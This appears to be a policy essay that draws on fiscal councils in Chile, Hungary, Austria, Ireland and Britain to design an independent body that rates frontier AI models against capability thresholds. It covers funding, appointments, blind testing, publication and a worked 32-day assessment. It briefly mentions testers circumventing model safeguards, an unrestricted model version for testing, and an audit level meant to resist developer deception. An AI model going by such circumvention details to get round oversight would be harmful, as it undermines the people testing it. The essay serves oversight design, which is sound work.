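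Fiscal councils that produce forecasts need more staff. *Independent fiscal institutions* (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024) sorts the councils of OECD countries into four types. Those that produce official forecasts have more than 50 staff on average, while the smallest type, which concentrates on compliance with fiscal rules, has fewer than ten. The median EU council has 6.5 staff and a budget of about €900,000.

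An independent assessment body could run its own tests and rate the model, endorse or reject the developer's rating, or only comment on it. Endorsement produces a formal decision with little work, but it favours the developer in close cases. Suppose the threshold is 50 and competent testers could defend any figure between 46 and 54. If the developer reports 47, the body would have to endorse that rating because it is defensible. A body that makes its own estimate can instead choose the figure it considers most likely.

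The main objection to independent assessment is that it duplicates work and that outsiders may find less than the developer does, as they did when testing Astra's hacking ability. To limit duplication, the body should run full tests only for capabilities that may be near a threshold. Because it may miss capabilities the developer found, it should be able to raise a developer's rating but not lower it. A developer that exaggerated a capability for publicity would then also have to accept the obligation triggered by its rating.

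In Austria, the research institute WIFO produces the economic forecast that the government must use, and a separate council checks compliance with fiscal rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that an AI body would need both functions, but two departments of one body would probably be enough. The Commission warns that when a country has two councils, the public may find it harder to recognise either as the watchdog.

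### How binding should a finding be?

Chile requires its government to budget using estimates from two panels of outside experts. One panel estimates the average copper price over the next ten years, and the other estimates the economy's long-run trend. Copper provided about 16% of government revenue in the period that *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (Frankel, 2011) describes, and its price swings widely. In a boom, ministers are tempted to treat high prices as permanent and spend the proceeds, so the panels make that judgement instead. The government uses the estimates to calculate its structural balance, which is roughly what the budget balance would be at normal copper prices and output. It then adjusts its spending plans to meet its target for that balance.

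For example, suppose copper sells for $4 a pound, each dollar of the price brings in revenue worth 2% of GDP, and the target is a structural balance of zero. If the panel sets the long-run price at $3, the government has to save 2% of GDP. If ministers could set it themselves at $3.75, they would have to save only 0.5%.

The system held during the copper boom of 2003 to 2008, when the price rose to more than four times its 2001 level. The panel ruled that most of the increase was temporary, and the budget surplus reached almost 9% of GDP despite public pressure to spend. When the price fell, the government had savings to use in the recession.

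More recent results are worse. In 2024 Chile had a structural deficit of 3.2% of GDP, 1.3 points larger than its target. In its *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025), the country's fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, called a miss of this size extraordinary for a year without a crisis. Revenue was lower than budgeted, and the government did not cut spending enough to compensate. The expert panels couldn't prevent this because they set only the long-run figures, while the ministry's budget office forecasts each year's revenue.

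Chilean law requires the government to explain such a miss. Libertad y Desarrollo (2025), a free-market think tank, objected that explanations alone do not prevent a repeat. In October 2025 the think tank saw the same pattern of overestimated revenue and underestimated spending. The government later said that year-end tax receipts had surprised it, although El Mercurio (2026) reported that the government had received repeated warnings.

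EU law now includes a similar duty to comply or explain, which countries had to adopt by the end of 2025. Until then, most had applied it only after a breach of a fiscal rule. The Commission cautions that a legal duty does not guarantee a meaningful reply. In Denmark and the Netherlands, governments respond by tradition. Austria's government, which has voluntarily committed to replying, took more than two months to respond to its fiscal council in 2024. That delay may be tolerable in a budget cycle, but an AI developer could release and replace a model in that time.

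*Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011) describes a proposal to let Hungary's fiscal council reject an unrealistic budget unless two-thirds of parliament disagreed. Some people thought this would be undemocratic, and the final law didn't give the council that power. This objection is much weaker for AI because developers aren't elected. If the assessment body finds that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it can't rule this out, the obligation could apply automatically unless an elected minister publicly overrules the finding.

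A binding finding would also give developers more reason to challenge it in court or lobby over who runs the body. If only the rating were binding, disputes would shift to which safeguards it requires, much as errors in Chile appeared in a forecast that the panels did not control. The body should therefore also decide which safeguards are required under the developer's rules as they stood when the assessment began.

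### Surviving an unwelcome finding

Hungary's fiscal council had strong formal protections. Its three members had non-renewable nine-year terms, longer than two parliamentary terms, and could not have held political office in the previous four years. Parliament had elected them unanimously, and they had their own staff.

In November 2010 the council criticised the new government's draft 2011 budget for not showing in enough detail how the government had arrived at its main figures, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). It also considered the medium-term projections far too optimistic. A member of the governing party proposed cutting the council's funding to a small fraction of its request, and the government then abolished its staff. By the end of the year the council had lost all its funding. An unpaid, part-time chair and the heads of the central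 bank and the audit office took over, with a much narrower task.

Kopits chaired the old council, so he has an interest in how people remember it. But *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), by the economist Simon Wren-Lewis, also describes the change as an effective abolition. Protests in the press and a bad reaction in financial markets did not save the council. The government had a two-thirds majority and could change the constitution, so Kopits thinks probably only minimum standards in EU law could have protected it.

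*The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof, 2017) tries to explain when politicians tolerate a council. In its model, voters care about a government's competence, which they cannot observe directly, and about other things, such as its ideology. A council helps voters judge competence. A slightly unpopular government may welcome one, because evidence of competence could win it the election. A government with a large lead for reasons other than competence has more to lose, because the council might show that it is incompetent.

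Suppose a government that is behind would win 35% of the time without a council and 42% with one, while a government far ahead would win 90% of the time without a council and 80% with one. Only the government that is behind has an electoral reason to want a council. Hungary's popular new government fits this pattern, though one case is weak evidence for the theory.

The 2021 revision of the model no longer supports one of the 2017 version's recommendations. The 2017 version found that a council that monitors public debt would reduce borrowing, but in the revision, Beetsma and colleagues found that better information about debt has no effect on how much a government borrows. Both versions conclude that political changes can threaten councils, and the 2017 version recommends strong legal protection and support from several parties.

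A similar problem could arise in AI. Governments may want an assessment body after a serious incident, when it reassures the public, but regret it when a finding delays a popular product or a release by a company they regard as a national asset. The body's protections therefore need to be in place before its first controversial finding.

Protected funding is part of this, but it is rare among fiscal councils. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues found that only 14% of the institutions they studied had a legal guarantee of funding for several years, and 54% had a guaranteed budget line of their own. Ireland fixed its council's budget in law and linked it to price inflation. An OECD review (2021) found that this protected the council's independence, but that the budget was no longer comfortably enough. The council's tasks had grown, and salaries, its main expense, had risen faster than prices. If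 prices rise by 2% a year and salaries by 4%, a budget linked to prices pays for about 18% fewer staff after ten years.

An AI assessment body could be funded by a levy that developers pay into a central fund, like the one in the Gujarat experiment. The levy would have to keep pace with testers' salaries and computing costs, or the Irish problem would appear much sooner. If the levy were a share of developers' revenue, the body's income would also rise when lenient ratings helped the industry grow. It would be better to fix the total in law and divide it among the developers.

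Several rules can make appointments less dependent on the government of the day. In Italy, parliamentary committees shortlist ten candidates by a two-thirds majority. Chile replaces one of its council's five members each year, so no president can replace them all at once. Some countries allow foreigners to serve, which widens a small pool of candidates.

Many people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer, and some own shares in one. The body would be short of expertise without them, but hiring them unconditionally risks capture, where a regulator comes to share the interests of the industry it regulates. A reasonable compromise would require them to sell their shares and stay out of assessments of a former employer for two years. The body would also have to pay well. Several EU councils struggle to fill posts because they must use civil service pay scales.

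### Information without the conclusions

About three-quarters of EU councils have a legal right to the information they need, but the Commission reports that they still have trouble getting it. Hungary's old council could demand data, including confidential data, from any public institution, which had two weeks to supply it. Kopits describes the results as mixed. Ireland's council had good access to information for the forecasts it had to endorse but found it harder to get information for its other work.

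Access does not help much if the council has to accept the government's assumptions. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts, but the law requires it to assume that the government will carry out its stated policies. Casey (2024) explains in *From fiscal watchdogs to fiscal advocates* that a chancellor can announce implausibly low future spending or distant tax rises, and the OBR must include them. The published forecast can then make the public finances look healthier than the OBR believes they are.

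An AI assessor would have the same problem if it had to assume that planned safeguards will work or that customers will use a model only as intended. It should have access to the model, a version of it that rarely refuses requests, the developer's testing tools and the records of past tests. But it should not see the developer's scores or rating until it has recorded its own. Otherwise it may adopt some of the developer's bias, as outside budget forecasters can adopt a ministry's.

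Developers could reasonably object that a blind assessment wastes time, because they know their models best. Having developers share their tools with the body at the start answers much of this objection. Once both sides have recorded their ratings, they can compare results and correct mistakes, as long as the body publishes both its original and final ratings. A developer might still withhold its best tools. To discourage this, the law could require a senior employee to certify that the package of tools is complete, with a penalty for false certification.

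### Who decides when to publish?

All EU countries except France give their fiscal councils a formal right to communicate freely. France's council can publish opinions only on a defined list of budget laws. Control over timing can matter too. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must publish at least two forecasts a year, but the chancellor decides when. In September 2022, the government announced large budget changes in its "mini-budget" without an accompanying OBR forecast.

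The OECD principles recommend that councils publish their main work in their own name and on dates fixed in advance. AI releases don't follow a calendar, so the deadline would have to run from the developer's notice. If the body had to publish a finding 32 working days after notice, neither the developer nor a minister could delay it, and a missed deadline would be obvious.

Publication could help attackers by revealing which models are most dangerous or how testers got around their safeguards. The body could keep those details in a confidential annex, but it should always publish which threshold it considered, its rating, the developer's rating and a general account of its reasons. The developer could ask for redactions on security grounds, and a referee with a security clearance would decide within days. Even this much disclosure carries some risk, but if the finding were secret, the public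 could not tell whether anyone had acted on it.

### Checking the assessor's record

About two-thirds of EU councils have never had an external evaluation, though EU law now requires them. Some already examine their own errors. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau must submit a review of its economic forecasts to a scientific committee every three years. Austria's council publishes a breakdown of its budget forecast errors. It attributes parts of the error to the economic forecast, later data revisions and new government measures, and treats the remainder as its own fundamental error.

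An AI body could adapt the Austrian method. Suppose it rates a model at 46, and a new test a year later gives 53. Testers run the original version with the original tools for longer and get 49. Three of the seven extra points therefore came from the body's mistake of stopping too early. The other four probably came from better tools, which the body might have anticipated but could not have used. An institute in another country could repeat some of these tests so that the body is not the only judge of its own work.

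Such a review could also make the assessors too cautious, because a missed crossing can lead to a public disaster, while an unnecessary obligation mostly burdens one company. If the reviewers counted only missed crossings, the body could get a perfect record by declaring that every model might be dangerous. The reviewers should therefore also choose some models that the body could not confirm were below the threshold, test them much more thoroughly and report how many were in fact below it.

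### Existing proposals for AI

Three kinds of proposal would give outsiders a larger role. One is "frontier AI auditing", promoted by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines this as a process in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

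The levels would show readers how much confidence an audit deserves, which they cannot judge just from knowing that a company was audited. Auditing also covers a company's practices, so it could catch a missing safeguard that a capability test would not reveal. But the auditor's independence would depend on who appoints and pays them.

A second proposal, made by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), is for governments to set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield and Clark argue that competition would encourage better methods of regulation and draw on technical skills that governments lack. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a related system in which developers could gain some legal protection through certification by a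 private body.

Verifiers might also compete by being lenient, since developers choose among them. A government could revoke the licences of verifiers that are too lenient, but it would need its own tests to identify them. Assigning verifiers at random would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the market competition the proposal depends on.

The third approach is to strengthen state institutes. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give its AI institute more independence from ministers. The institute still tests models only with developers' agreement. A state institute does not have to win customers, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow could cut the institute's funding, as Hungary's government cut its council's.

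A state body could combine these approaches by choosing private testers, paying them from the levy, repeating some of their work and making the final finding itself. This would use scarce private expertise without letting developers choose their assessor.

### Scarce testers and fast releases

Fiscal councils manage with few people partly because they choose what to examine. Members of Hungary's parliament proposed some 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget. The council's staff selected about 300, spent three days estimating their effects, and found that the great majority broke a rule against measures that increase the deficit. An AI body could likewise give every new model a short set of tests and reserve full assessments for models that do unusually well or use new methods. Poor screening could miss a dangerous model, so the body should also fully assess a random sample of the models that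 appear safe.

Chile's panels show that outside experts can work to a tight schedule. For the 2026 budget, the government planned to convene them on 21 July and receive their estimates by 15 August, according to Plusmining's *2026 Budget*. But those experts estimate familiar quantities using methods the government supplies, whereas testing a new AI model can require new software, and the model may behave unexpectedly.

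The EU is also giving its councils time to develop. Governments will not have to seek their opinion on medium-term budget plans until May 2032, and then only if the councils have built up enough capacity. The Commission has not turned its minimum standards into a score, because it thinks assessing a council requires expert judgement about both its resources and its work. An AI body could similarly start by assessing one or two kinds of capability. But waiting until 2032 to give it any power would be too slow, because developers are already making these decisions.

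A national body also has limited reach over foreign developers. It could bar them from its market until they submit to an assessment, but a small country might lose the product, and people elsewhere could still use it. Several countries could agree to accept one another's findings, so that a developer faced one full assessment instead of one in each country. Kopits recounts that a plan for a single EU-wide budget watchdog failed, and he preferred common minimum standards for national councils. Common standards for national AI assessment bodies may likewise be easier to establish than a world AI regulator. They would still leave out countries that refuse to join, and a developer might seek its assessment from the most lenient member unless cases were assigned by lot.

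### One release, from notice to finding

The design below combines these choices for a model that a company plans to sell. Its illustrative costs assume $10,000 per tester per week, including overheads, and $1 million of computing for a full assessment.

| Step | Working days after notice | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives notice and files the rules then in force | 0 | Little money, but the body learns the release plans |
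| Three testers screen the model | 1–3 | $20,000 |
| Twelve testers run the independent assessment | 4–23 | $480,000, plus $1 million of computing |
| Both sides compare results and repeat disputed tests | 24–28 | $60,000 |
| The developer responds and a referee settles redactions | 29–31 | $20,000 |
| The body publishes its finding | 32 | Some sensitive information may become public |
| Testers examine the model again | About six months after release | $120,000 |

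Suppose the threshold is 50 and tests have a standard error of 3 points. To be 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, testers need a score under about 45.1. Suppose screening also shows the model has improved sharply at hacking. The body then chooses twelve testers by lot from its own staff and approved private firms. The developer supplies the model and its tools but keeps its own scores sealed.

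On day 23 both sides record their results. The developer scores the model at 44 and rates it below the threshold, while the testers score it at 51. When they compare their work, they find that the developer stopped each attempt after four hours, but the testers let the model work for two days. The developer repeats its tests with the longer limit and gets 49. The body concludes that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so the developer must treat it as having done so.

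The developer has three days to reply and to request redactions, and the referee agrees to remove the description of one software flaw. On day 32 the body publishes the original scores of 44 and 51, the reason for the difference and the safeguards that the developer's filed rules require. The developer can release the model once the body confirms that those safeguards are in place. It can also appeal to a separate panel, which has five working days to decide, but the safeguards remain compulsory in the meantime.

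If the developer runs its own four weeks of tests at the same time as the body, the process delays the release by about 12 working days. If it finishes its own tests before giving notice, the delay is the full 32 days. Installing missing safeguards could take much longer, but the developer's own rules would have required that work after an honest high rating.

If a threshold applies during development, the developer needs to notify the body earlier, before large-scale internal use or as soon as its own results suggest that the model is close to the threshold. Otherwise a research model that the developer never plans to sell would go unassessed, as OpenAI's internal model did before the Hugging Face attack. The developer could continue limited work under the stricter controls while the body tests the model, though these controls can be expensive, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra was.

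The whole assessment, including the later test, would cost about $1.7 million. That is 0.34% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $500 million, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin. At 20 full assessments a year, the body would need about 32 full-time testers and $34 million, not counting leadership, offices and the screening of other models. For comparison, Spain's fiscal council, one of the largest in the EU, has 67 staff and a budget of about €11 million. If the body fully assessed 100 releases a year, it would need about 160 testers, and finding them would probably be harder than raising the money.
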